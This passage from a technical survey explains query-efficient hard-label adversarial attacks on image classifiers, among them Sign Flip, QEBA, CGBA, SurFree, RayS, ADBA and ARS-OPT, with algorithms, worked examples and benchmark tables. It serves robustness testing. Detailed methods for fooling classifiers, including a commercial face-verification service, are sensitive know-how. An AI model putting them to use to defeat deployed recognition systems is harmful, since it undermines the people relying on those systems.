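| 31 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The starting probability of 0.001 gives about three flips on this image, close to the best value in the table. The maximum of 0.01 gives about 31, which is too many. Once only a quarter of the signs are wrong, one flip works better than three, with an average correction of 0.25 compared with 0.19. The number of flips should therefore fall as the match improves, and the adjustment rule lowers it when too many attempts fail.

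Weilun Chen and colleagues point out that when more than half the signs are already right, a random flip is more likely to lower the match than to raise it, which they say explains why the attack rejects so many flips. The attack can still accept a harmful flip when the image is far from the decision boundary, because the model may keep giving the wrong label. Shrinking the perturbation brings the image closer to the boundary, where a harmful flip is more likely to restore the original label.

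### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 and the 953 of the first 1,000 validation images that it classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it brought the ℓ∞ distortion down to 0.031, or 8 brightness steps, within 2,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 10,000 for targeted ones. In the targeted tests, every attack started from the same perturbation. The evolutionary attack in the table is a 2019 method developed for face recognition. The medians cover only successful attacks.

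| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 40.2% | 660 | 47.5% | 4,338 |
| Sign-OPT | 19.7% | 730 | 21.5% | 5,438 |
| Evolutionary attack | 19.4% | 1,076 | 38.0% | 3,611 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.1% | 503 | 86.9% | 3,197 |
| Sign Flip without flips | 9.1% | Not reported | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Sign Flip | 95.4% | 282 | 99.4% | 1,246 |

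In the untargeted tests, Sign Flip failed to reduce the distortion to the limit within 2,000 queries on about 44 of the 953 images, and HopSkipJump failed on about 123. The difference in median queries probably understates Sign Flip's advantage, because Sign Flip's median includes images on which HopSkipJump failed, which were presumably harder.

The comparison with HopSkipJump is the most useful, because the boundary attack and the evolutionary attack ran in their original versions, which aren't designed for ℓ∞. HopSkipJump's success rate here also looks plausible, because in its own paper about 70% of its untargeted examples on CIFAR-10 met the same limit after 1,000 queries, though on a different ResNet.

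With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump completes about eight iterations on an image of this size and spends most of the queries on estimating normals. Sign Flip completes nearly 1,000 iterations, testing one shrinking step and one flip in each. In ℓ∞, HopSkipJump discards much of what it measures because it keeps only the sign of each entry in its estimate, whereas Sign Flip works on the signs directly.

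Removing the flips cut the untargeted success rate from 95.4% to 9.1%, well below the 43.0% that Weilun Chen and colleagues obtained with random corners. This is because the shrinking step alone can change an entry's sign only when the entry is smaller than α, so most signs stay as they were in the starting image. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) credits both noise projection and random sign flips with the attack's large improvement over earlier ones, but the ablation suggests that nearly all of the search comes from the flips.

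The untargeted test was also easy, since random corners, at 43.0%, beat three of the four rival attacks. The targeted results are stronger evidence. There, Sign Flip succeeded on almost every image, and its median number of queries was less than half of HopSkipJump's.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) limited Sign Flip to a change of 4 brightness steps and 1,000 queries, and it succeeded on no more than 40% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The smaller limit and larger images make that test harder, so the result doesn't contradict those on CIFAR-10, but a tester shouldn't expect 95% success under different conditions.

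In a test on Tencent's commercial face verification service, Sign Flip succeeded on 9 of 10 image pairs, while the next best attack succeeded on 5.

### A return to accepting and rejecting

Sign Flip returns to the boundary attack's method of making random changes and keeping only those that succeed. Both alternate between a move that brings the image closer to the original and one that keeps the distance the same, and both adjust the size of these moves based on recent success rates. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, accordingly groups both as random-search methods, separate from HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

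Sign Flip and the boundary attack differ mainly in the move that keeps the distance the same. The boundary attack changes every entry of the perturbation slightly and stays on a sphere around the original image, while Sign Flip changes a few entries by the largest possible amount and stays on the surface of a box. If every entry is at its limit, flipping 0.1% of the signs moves the image by about 6% of the perturbation's ℓ2 length, compared with an initial 1% for the boundary attack's sideways move in Foolbox.

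Sign Flip also accepts or rejects each of its two moves separately, whereas in the boundary attack a failure of either move leaves the image unchanged. So even when the perturbation can't yet shrink, its signs may still improve.

Large changes help on services that accept only 8-bit image files, where rounding defeats HopSkipJump's default probes. In Sign Flip, reversing the sign of an entry at the limit of 8 brightness steps changes it by 16 steps, which easily survives rounding. Rounding can still interfere with the shrinking step if α falls well below one brightness step.

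Like the boundary attack, Sign Flip discards most of the information in a rejected step. If reversing a group of signs restores the original label, those signs were probably right on balance, at least near the boundary. The attack doesn't record this, because it updates the individual flip probabilities only after a success. The 2020 paper also doesn't prove that the search converges.

Even so, random search seems to suit ℓ∞ well. In untargeted ℓ∞ tests against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found that random-search attacks generally needed fewer queries than those that estimate gradients. Within the random-search group, they singled out Sign Flip and RayS for reducing the perturbation in few queries. RayS, which also searches over signs, had the best results in the group. CISA, which estimates gradients with the help of a surrogate model, had the steepest early reduction of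 any attack tested. Baoyuan Wu is an author of both the benchmark and the Sign Flip paper, so the test is not fully independent, although Sign Flip did not come first.

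## Later methods that make better use of the boundary's normal

Most later ℓ2 attacks in this line keep HopSkipJump's loop, which finds a boundary point, estimates the normal there, moves, and searches back to the boundary. QEBA changes how the attack samples the probes it uses to estimate the normal, while the Tangent Attack, CGBA and TtBA change how it uses the estimate. SurFree, by contrast, uses no queries to estimate the normal.

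### QEBA: probes from a smaller space

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, changed only the random directions that HopSkipJump uses as probes. For a 224×224 colour photograph, QEBA draws them from a space of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number, and has three versions:

- QEBA-S draws a random 56×56 image and enlarges it with bilinear interpolation.
- QEBA-F mixes only the lowest spatial frequencies at random and converts the result into an image.
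- QEBA-I mixes patterns that account for most of the variation in other models' gradients. Li and colleagues computed these patterns from five networks and 280,000 ImageNet photographs.

A theorem in the paper gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. For very short, mutually perpendicular probes it is

c·ρ·√(B/n),

where B is the number of probes, n is the dimension of the smaller space, ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in that space, and c is about 0.8. With 100 probes over the whole image, the cosine is 0.02. Li and colleagues found that ρ could reach 0.5 in a space a sixteenth the size, for which the formula gives 0.04, as much as 400 probes would give in the full space. (The paper says about 0.06.)

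The space has to be well chosen, because a random one of the same size would have a ρ of about 0.25, which cancels the benefit of the smaller n. A fixed space also limits the estimate. If ρ is 0.5, the cosine can't exceed 0.5 however many probes the attack uses.

Li and colleagues compared QEBA with HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table gives success rates at ℓ2 thresholds of 12.3 and 3.9, which were converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

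| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16% / 2% | 50% / 6% | 84% / 28% |
| QEBA-S | 40% / 8% | 74% / 32% | 98% / 70% |
| QEBA-F | 42% / 6% | 76% / 30% | 96% / 66% |
| QEBA-I | 36% / 4% | 74% / 20% | 98% / 68% |

At the stricter threshold, QEBA-S did slightly better with 10,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 20,000, so it needed roughly half as many. At the looser threshold, it saved a little less than half. Each pair of images accounts for two percentage points, so the differences between the three versions mean little. QEBA-I needs other models and a large image collection, and these results don't justify the extra effort.

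Li and colleagues also adapted the estimator to services that accept only 8-bit images. The attack rounds each probe before sending it, then multiplies the label by the change that remains after rounding instead of the original change. This corrects the direction, but HopSkipJump's default probes are still so short that rounding erases them.

### One plane and one decision

QEBA improves the estimate of the boundary's normal, while the Tangent Attack, CGBA and TtBA take the estimate as given. Like HopSkipJump, these three methods choose a new ray from the original image x within the plane that contains x, the current boundary point z and the estimated normal v. They differ in how they set the angle by which the ray turns from its current direction towards v.

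Suppose the boundary is flat, so that it crosses the plane in a straight line, and let r be the distance from x to z. If the best turn is ψ, a turn of θ puts the boundary at a distance of

r·cos ψ / cos(θ − ψ).

The distance falls until θ reaches ψ, then rises, returning to r at θ = 2ψ. The attacker doesn't know ψ, which depends on how good the estimate is.

HopSkipJump turns the ray on a fixed schedule. If v is roughly perpendicular to the ray, the step of r/√t turns the ray by 45° in the first iteration, 27° in the fourth and 11° in the twenty-fifth. If the best turn in the fourth iteration were only 5°, turning by 27° would increase the distance by about 7%.

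### The Tangent Attack

The Tangent Attack, introduced in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021), uses an imaginary hemisphere of radius R around z, on the wrong-label side of the boundary. HopSkipJump would move straight along v to the top of this hemisphere, whereas the Tangent Attack moves to a point where a line from x is tangent to it.

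In the two-pixel example used for Sign-OPT, x is at the origin and the label changes once the first coordinate exceeds 3. Suppose z is (3, 4), at distance 5 from x, and R is 2. The normal is (1, 0), so HopSkipJump moves to (5, 4), and the line from there back to x crosses the boundary at (3, 2.4), at distance 3.84. The line from the tangent point, (3.99, 2.26), crosses at (3, 1.70), at distance 3.45. The nearest boundary point is at distance 3.

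In the high-dimensional space of real images, infinitely many lines from x touch the hemisphere. Ma, Guo and colleagues prove that the best tangent point lies in the plane of x, z and v, so a formula gives it without a search. The proof assumes a flat boundary and an exact normal. The attack starts with R = r/√t, halves R until the tangent point has the wrong label, and then runs the usual binary search towards x. A second version replaces the hemisphere with a narrower semi-ellipsoid to handle curved boundaries.

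Assuming an exact normal is optimistic, because on large images the estimate is usually more than 80 degrees off. But the tangent point has another advantage that doesn't depend on the normal being exact. A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the tangent point is √(r² − R²) from x, which is always less than r. A wrong label there therefore guarantees that the attack has made progress, while a wrong label at HopSkipJump's test point does not.

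The next table gives mean ℓ2 distortions in targeted attacks on two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and SENet-154, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It includes a combined method in which the Tangent Attack uses QEBA-S's estimate of the normal.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 95.3 / 63.5 | 52.5 / 30.1 | 30.4 / 16.3 |
| Tangent Attack | 80.3 / 55.3 | 42.1 / 25.0 | 25.6 / 13.9 |
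| QEBA-S | 79.6 / 55.4 | 35.2 / 22.0 | 18.4 / 11.2 |
| QEBA-S with tangent step | 75.6 / 52.3 | 33.1 / 20.6 | 17.8 / 11.0 |

On Inception-v3, the Tangent Attack needed about 8,000 queries to match HopSkipJump's result at 10,000. Reducing the dimension helped much more. Adding the tangent step to QEBA-S, which already reduces the dimension, improved the result by only about 3% at 10,000 queries.

The benefit nearly disappears in untargeted attacks. At 10,000 queries, the Tangent Attack averaged 7.79 on Inception-v3, compared with 7.97 for HopSkipJump, and was slightly worse on ResNet-101 (4.11 compared with 4.02). Results were also close on CIFAR-10. There was no general gain in ℓ∞, which makes sense because the tangent point minimises straight-line distance rather than the largest change to an entry.

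Ma, Guo and colleagues suggest that the targeted results are better because the boundary of a target class is smoother. But in *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) later traced the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, and found it nearly flat in the untargeted cases and sharply curved in the targeted ones. The sample is small, but the guaranteed progress of an accepted tangent point seems a better explanation than smoothness.

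### CGBA: searching along a semicircle

CGBA looks for the best turn instead of following a schedule. It searches the semicircle whose diameter is the line from x to z, on the side towards v. A turn of θ puts the query at a distance of r·cos θ from x.

The semicircle works because of a fact from school geometry: lines from the two ends of a diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle. So where a straight boundary through z crosses the semicircle, the line from x meets that boundary at a right angle. The crossing is therefore the nearest boundary point in the plane. An iteration runs as follows:

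1. Estimate the normal at z with 30√t probes.
2. Query the semicircle at turns of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, until the model returns the original label.
3. Run a binary search on the angle between that turn and the current direction.

In the two-pixel example, the 45° turn leads to (3.5, 0.5), which has the wrong label, and the 67.5° turn leads to (1.85, −0.48), which has the original label. The search between these two angles ends at 53.1°, at the point (3, 0), which is at the minimum distance of 3 from x. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to x than z is, so the distortion can't rise.

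Tangent points also lie on this semicircle, so the Tangent Attack accepts the first adversarial point it finds there, while CGBA looks for the last adversarial point along it.

An inaccurate estimate of the normal harms CGBA less than GeoDA, a 2020 attack that searches from x along the estimated normal. If the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals is 0.05, GeoDA's search line meets a flat boundary 20 times as far from x as the boundary's nearest point. CGBA combines the estimate with the current direction, so it can use whatever part of the estimate is helpful.

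When the wrong-label region is narrow, as with a single target label, the search along the semicircle can leave it early and stop at a poor point. Reza and colleagues added CGBA-H for this case. It tries half the angle between the current direction and v, then a quarter, and so on, until a point on the semicircle has the desired label. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to x. In the flat two-pixel example, this gives a distance of 3.35, worse than CGBA's 3, but on a curved boundary the straight-line search can get closer.

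The table gives median ℓ2 distortions for attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs or pairs of photographs at 224×224 pixels. The Tangent Attack results are for its semi-ellipsoid version.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Tangent Attack, untargeted | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| SurFree, untargeted | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
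| CGBA, untargeted | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H, untargeted | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack, targeted | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
| CGBA, targeted | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

In untargeted attacks, CGBA reached 2.55 with 2,500 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to reach about the same level (2.49). In targeted attacks, CGBA-H reached 9.47 with 10,000 queries, and HopSkipJump needed between 15,000 and 20,000 to match it. Plain CGBA is a poor choice for short targeted attacks, because it was well behind HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries. In the table, the tangent step also helps much less than the 2021 paper reports.

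CGBA's lead comes only partly from the semicircle. By default it also draws its probes from 56×56 frequencies per colour channel, whereas standard HopSkipJump uses the full image space. A further untargeted test on 100 images roughly separates the effect of this smaller space from the rest. With 168×168 frequencies, more than half of the full space, CGBA's median was 10.49 at 1,000 queries and 1.19 at 10,000. With 56×56 it was 5.29 and 0.88. HopSkipJump's medians were 13.42 and 2.49, so most of the gain at 1,000 queries comes from the smaller space, while most of the gain at 10,000 comes from the semicircle and the smaller batches.

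The same test shows how ρ limits the attack. With only about 19×19 frequencies, CGBA did well at 1,000 queries (4.81) but had reached only 1.41 at 10,000, so shrinking the space too far is a disadvantage when the tester can make many queries.

### TtBA: a weighted mix of two directions

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, write the new ray as a weighted sum:

new direction = current direction + k·v,

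where both directions have length 1. The weight k is not fixed in advance. The attack uses binary search to find k_bridge, the weight at which the boundary is exactly as far away as it was along the current direction. It then sets k to two-thirds of k_bridge. Each trial weight needs only one query, because Sign-OPT's single-query test works here too.

If the boundary is flat, k_bridge turns the ray by 2ψ, and the best turn is ψ. When v is perpendicular to the current direction, the best weight for small turns is therefore close to half of k_bridge. Wang and colleagues chose two-thirds because they observed that it was close to optimal. On a flat boundary, it is only slightly worse than the best weight. For example, if the best turn is 10°, k_bridge is 0.36, and two-thirds of it turns the ray by 13.6°, which shortens the distance by 1.3% instead of 1.5%. Curvature in real boundaries may explain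 why the best fraction is higher than one half.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, describes TtBA as more efficient than other attacks that use a normal, and mentions a curvature check that helps it escape local optima. Wang and colleagues report that TtBA outperformed earlier attacks on most of the models they tested, with data sets from MNIST to ImageNet. On a flat boundary, CGBA already finds the best turn in the plane, so any advantage TtBA has over it would have to come from curved boundaries, from leaving local optima, or from a search that needs fewer queries.

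### SurFree: random directions instead of a normal

Maho and colleagues designed SurFree in 2020 for budgets of a few hundred to 1,000 queries. They point out that the best image found so far doesn't improve while HopSkipJump or QEBA probes the boundary, so distortion plotted against queries has long plateaus. On a 224×224 photograph, HopSkipJump's first two iterations take about 295 queries, so an attacker with a budget of 300 can complete at most two.

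SurFree draws a random direction perpendicular to the current ray and searches along a semicircle in the plane the two span. CGBA later adopted the same kind of semicircular search. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) identifies the choice of plane as the difference between SurFree and CGBA.

Maho and colleagues derive the semicircle by finding the turn most likely to shorten the distance by a chosen fraction a. Its cosine is 1 − a, whatever the unknown angle of the boundary. For a 2% reduction, for example, the turn is 11.5°. On a flat boundary, this turn succeeds only if the best turn in that plane is at least 11.5° and on the same side, so the attack has to consider both sides. After each search, it moves to a new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.

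If the boundary is flat, SurFree finds the nearest boundary point after working through every direction. That would take 150,527 directions on a 224×224 photograph, so the guarantee is of no practical use there. SurFree saves queries by searching only low frequencies. It beat HopSkipJump at every query budget in Reza and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, though the smaller search space probably explains part of its advantage.

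Whether skipping the normal estimate saves queries should depend on α, again the angle between the ray and the true normal. On a flat boundary in d dimensions, a full search in one random plane raises cos²α by sin²α/d on average, while a batch of B probes followed by CGBA's search raises it by about (2B/πd)·sin⁴α. Early in an attack, when α is close to 90°, searching one random plane raises cos²α about as much as 1.6 probes do. But each plane takes several queries, to test both sides and refine the turn, while each probe takes one.

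So estimating the normal should give more progress per query unless the budget is too small to use the estimate. With very few queries, SurFree has the advantage because it improves the image almost at once, while the other attacks are still making the first batch of queries for their estimate.

Reza and colleagues write that they refute the claim that avoiding normal estimation saves queries, and their tests mostly support this. With default settings, CGBA beats SurFree at 1,000 queries (6.03 against 8.44, where lower is better). With 168×168 frequencies, however, SurFree was ahead at 1,000 queries (8.93 against 10.49), and CGBA led by 2,500 (4.09 against 4.79). SurFree is therefore a reasonable choice when the budget is about 1,000 queries or less and the tester has no good way to shrink the search space.

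*Triangle Attack* (2021) takes a similar approach. It picks a random line through x, which defines a plane together with the current adversarial image. In that plane, it tries different angles for a triangle with corners at x and the adversarial image until the model mislabels the third corner. In the ResNet-50 test, its median was 6.26 at 1,000 queries, close to CGBA's, but fell only to 4.73 at 20,000, far worse than even HopSkipJump's.

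### What a normal estimate costs

The size of the first batch of probes makes a large difference when the query budget is small. HopSkipJump starts with 100 probes and completes about five iterations in 1,000 queries on a 224×224 photograph. CGBA starts with 30 and completes about eleven, if each boundary search takes 15 queries. Ma, Guo and colleagues tested this setting in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and found that smaller first batches generally did better, though 5 probes did worse than 30. Some of the query use that critics attribute to normal estimation is due to HopSkipJump's default batch size.

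More recent work is divided on whether estimating the normal is worth the queries. TtBA (2025) still builds on this estimate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* argues that attacks of this kind typically need many queries, and searches over signs instead, focusing particularly on budgets below 100 queries. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, uses an evolution strategy, which adapts its random sampling to earlier results, and compares it with CGBA, among other attacks.

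These positions are compatible because they concern different query budgets. CGBA's first two batches use 72 probes, so 100 queries allow about two moves. At 1,000 queries or more, the ℓ2 results favour estimating the normal, provided the attack works in a reduced space and searches for the best turn.

In targeted attacks, choosing a better starting image can reduce distortion more than the first thousand queries of normal estimation. Reza and colleagues found that starting from one random picture of the target class gave an initial distortion of around 85. Choosing the best of 50 such pictures lowered it by more than 30 and took about 110 extra queries. HopSkipJump, starting from a single random picture, still had a distortion of 64.27 after 1,000 queries.

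## Later methods that search for the nearest boundary along a ray

OPT's objective, g(θ), is the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along direction θ. RayS and ADBA minimise this distance in the ℓ∞ norm without estimating a gradient, by testing one sign vector after another. ARS-OPT keeps Sign-OPT's gradient estimate but uses it to take better steps, while Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT add directions from a surrogate model. Two attacks from 2026, DPAttack and GuidedRay, return to sign vectors and focus on where the search starts.

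### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, consider only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. Every entry of the image then changes by the same amount, so the distance to the boundary is also the ℓ∞ distortion. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a plus sign for every entry and no recorded distance.
2. Flip all the signs in one block of entries. The first block is the whole image.
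3. Query the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the model gives the original label, discard the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, run a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keep the flip.
5. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and go through them again.

Step 3 is Sign-OPT's single-query test, but RayS acts on each answer immediately instead of averaging many of them.

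Suppose an image has eight pixels, and its label changes once

3a₁ + 2a₂ − 2a₃ + a₄ − 4a₅ − 3a₆ − a₇ + 2a₈

exceeds 0.72, where a₁ is the change to the first pixel, and so on. If every pixel changes by r in the direction of its sign, the boundary is at r = 0.72 divided by the sum of the signed coefficients. The table follows the search, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Pixels flipped | Signs tested | Distance to boundary | Result |
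|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | − − − − − − − − | 0.360 | Keep |
| 1–4 | + + + + − − − − | 0.072 | Keep |
| 5–8 | + + + + + + + + | Never reached | Discard |
| 1–2 | − − + + − − − − | Never reached | Discard |
| 3–4 | + + − − − − − − | 0.060 | Keep |
| 5–6 | + + − − + + − − | Never reached | Discard |
| 7–8 | + + − − − − + + | 0.051 | Keep |
| 4 | + + − + − − + + | 0.045 | Keep |
| 7 | + + − + − − − + | 0.040 | Keep |

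The other six single-pixel flips increase the distance. The search tries 15 flips in total and discards nine of them after one query each. If a binary search takes 10 queries, the whole run takes 75, half as many as it would take to measure all 15 directions. The search saves more queries later in an attack, when most flips fail.

The final signs here are the best possible because the model is linear. For a general model, Chen and Gu prove only that, with enough queries, the search ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. On a 224×224 colour photograph, flipping each entry individually would take at least 150,528 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries covers at most the first 8,191 flips, which reach blocks of about 37 entries, and part of the next round. In practice, RayS therefore searches over strips of neighbouring entries, which works because neighbouring gradient entries tend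 to be similar.

RayS has no step sizes or batch sizes to tune. Chen and Gu compared it with three earlier attacks in untargeted ℓ∞ tests on 1,000 images per model, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The distortion limits were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

| Model attacked | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
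|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 20.9% (2,617) | 62.8% (3,188) | 91.2% (154) | 100% (47) |
| CIFAR-10 network | 31.0% (1,531) | 60.1% (1,649) | 99.7% (714) | 99.8% (344) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 14.2% (656) | 36.0% (2,434) | 19.9% (183) | 99.8% (296) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 21.9% (1,674) | 39.9% (1,625) | 23.7% (362) | 98.9% (370) |

HopSkipJump's 19.9% success rate on ImageNet is hard to believe and suggests that something went wrong with the baseline. In its own paper, its median ℓ∞ distortion on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of those attacks met the 0.05 limit in half the budget. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison is more informative, both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, and RayS needed about half as many queries. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark also supports RayS's advantage, ranking it first among random-search attacks in ℓ∞.

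Chen and Gu also recommend RayS for checking whether a defence is as robust as it looks. They attacked five defended CIFAR-10 models with up to 40,000 queries. On a model with standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), accuracy was 50.6% under the white-box attack PGD and 54.0% under RayS. As expected, PGD was the stronger attack. On a newer defence, Adversarial Interpolation Training, accuracy was 75.3% under PGD but 46.9% under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that PGD's loss function can incorrectly rank unsuccessful images by how close they are to succeeding, while RayS compares distances to the boundary directly.

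### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

RayS still runs a full binary search every time a flip succeeds. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by finding only which of two directions has the closer boundary. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the same distance. If only one of them gets a wrong label, that one has the closer boundary.

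Suppose the recorded distance is 0.20 and the boundary, unknown to the attacker, lies at 0.17 along candidate A and 0.12 along candidate B. At 0.20 both candidates get a wrong label, so the attack halves the distance. At 0.10 both get the original label, so it tries 0.15, where only B gets a wrong label. ADBA keeps B and records 0.15, after six queries. RayS would use about 18 queries, including the two initial checks, to locate both boundaries to within 0.001.

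(The printed pseudocode moves the test distance before it updates the interval, which would send the search into the wrong half. The written description has the right order.)

The recorded distance is now too large, because B's true boundary is at 0.12. The attack could later replace B with a direction whose boundary is at 0.14, since that also passes a test at 0.15. Wang and colleagues tried adding a comparison with the current best direction, but on ResNet-50 this raised the average from 769 to 843 queries and slightly lowered the success rate. ADBA also keeps at most one flip from each pair, even if both would have helped, whereas RayS can keep both.

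A second version, ADBA-md, chooses the test distance more carefully. Let p be the probability that a candidate's boundary is closer than the test distance. If the two candidates are independent, the test separates them with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The best test distance is therefore the median of the distribution of boundary distances. If each test succeeds half the time, separating a pair takes two tests on average, or four queries.

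Flipping a small block usually changes the boundary distance only a little, so the median is more than halfway to the recorded distance. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to distances measured on 100 images, and its median is at about 73% of that distance. In the example, the second test would be at 0.146, which separates A from B after four queries instead of six.

The evidence for the assumptions is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. To show that both candidates' distances follow the same distribution, they cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.000001, but a value that small normally means that the distributions differ. They also report that ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, close to the predicted four. These averages don't test the prediction, because they include pairs discarded after two queries when neither candidate improved on the current distance.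 The choice of distance is still useful in practice. ADBA-md used about a fifth fewer queries per pair than ADBA and, although it needed more pairs, 6–20% fewer queries in total.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on six ImageNet models with RayS's distortion limit and query budget. ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images for every model and used 35–58% fewer queries on average than RayS. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md used an average of 686 queries and a median of 273, compared with 1,244 and 721 for RayS. When limited to 1,000 queries, the two versions succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%. With the curve fitted on ResNet-50, ADBA-md also used fewer queries on CIFAR-10, averaging 482 compared with 813 for RayS.

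ADBA stops as soon as its recorded distance is within the limit. A tester who wants the smallest distortion, not just a success rate, should keep it running and finish with a binary search.

### ARS-OPT: Sign-OPT with momentum

In ℓ2, Sign-OPT moves straight down its estimated slope and then starts afresh. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, also carries momentum from earlier steps. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead of the current one. Besides the direction θ, the attack maintains a second vector, m, which starts equal to θ and accumulates past movements. One iteration runs as follows:

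1. Look ahead: θ' = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Combine q single-query signs at θ' into a direction v of length 1, as Sign-OPT does. Then measure the slope along v with binary searches: s = [g(θ' + εv) − g(θ')]/ε.
3. Update both vectors: θ ← θ' − (s/L)·v and m ← m − (ζ/α)·(s/C)·v.

Here L is an upper estimate of how fast the gradient of g can change, and C is the average squared cosine between v and the true gradient. For 200 directions, C is about 0.04 on a 32×32 colour image and 0.0005 on a 299×299 one. Because v captures so little of the gradient, s·v is far too short on average. Dividing by C corrects the average but makes the estimate much noisier, so the corrected estimate is used only for m. The weight α is the positive solution of α² = ζγ(1 − α), where ζ = C²/L and γ is multiplied by 1 − α at every iteration.

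For an idealised version of the attack, and assuming that g is smooth and convex, Xu and colleagues prove that after T iterations the expected gap between g(θ) and its minimum is at most

(starting gap + γ₀D²/2) / (1 + T·√(γ₀ζ)/2)²,

where γ₀ is the starting value of γ and D is the distance from the first direction to the best one. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. As with Sign-OPT's rate, the convexity assumption can't hold exactly.

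The constants also matter, because √ζ is proportional to C. Even with the best choice of γ₀, the bound can't guarantee that the gap has halved until T reaches 2/C. On a 299×299 image with 200 directions, that is about 4,200 iterations, or more than 800,000 queries, so the case for ARS-OPT has to rest on experiments.

The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for 1,000 ImageNet images. None of the attacks in it uses a surrogate model. QEBA, CGBA-H and ARS-OPT-S draw their random directions from a reduced space. For ARS-OPT-S, this space is 56×56 pixels with three colour channels.

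| Model, goal and queries | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | QEBA | CGBA-H | ARS-OPT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | 48.23 | 46.60 | 16.54 | 15.12 | 25.02 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.66 | 4.10 | 3.92 |
| Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | 16.28 | 12.69 | 9.25 | 11.56 | 7.38 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted, 2,000 | 53.40 | 41.91 | 31.11 | 29.24 | 23.04 |
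| Swin Transformer, untargeted, 10,000 | 9.90 | 7.21 | 7.02 | 7.81 | 3.99 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted, 20,000 | 19.95 | 6.96 | 8.91 | 10.83 | 3.79 |

Momentum helps most in targeted attacks, especially on the Swin Transformer, where Sign-OPT gets stuck and ARS-OPT reaches about a third of Sign-OPT's distortion. This result fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that the lookahead step lowers the risk of stopping at a local minimum. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, however, ARS-OPT does slightly worse than Sign-OPT.

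ARS-OPT-S is the best surrogate-free attack in four of the table's six rows, but QEBA and CGBA-H are well ahead of it on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries. Xu and colleagues don't report Sign-OPT in the same reduced space, so it is unclear how much of ARS-OPT-S's lead over Sign-OPT comes from momentum.

### Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT: adding a surrogate model

Ma and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate model to get a direction. They find where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and compute the gradient of the surrogate's score margin there, holding the distance fixed. They prove that this gradient points along the same line as the gradient of the surrogate's version of g. If the ray never enters the target class on the surrogate during a targeted attack, the method picks another class for the surrogate's calculation.

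Prior-Sign-OPT treats the surrogate's direction as one more probe, with a weight of +1 or −1 like the random ones. Prior-OPT first combines the random probes into a single direction, as Sign-OPT does. It then uses binary searches to measure the slope of g along that direction and the surrogate's, and weights each direction by its slope. With one surrogate, this takes only two extra distance measurements per iteration.

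The weighting makes a large difference. Let a be the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient. Prior-OPT's average squared cosine is approximately

a² + (1 − a²)·C,

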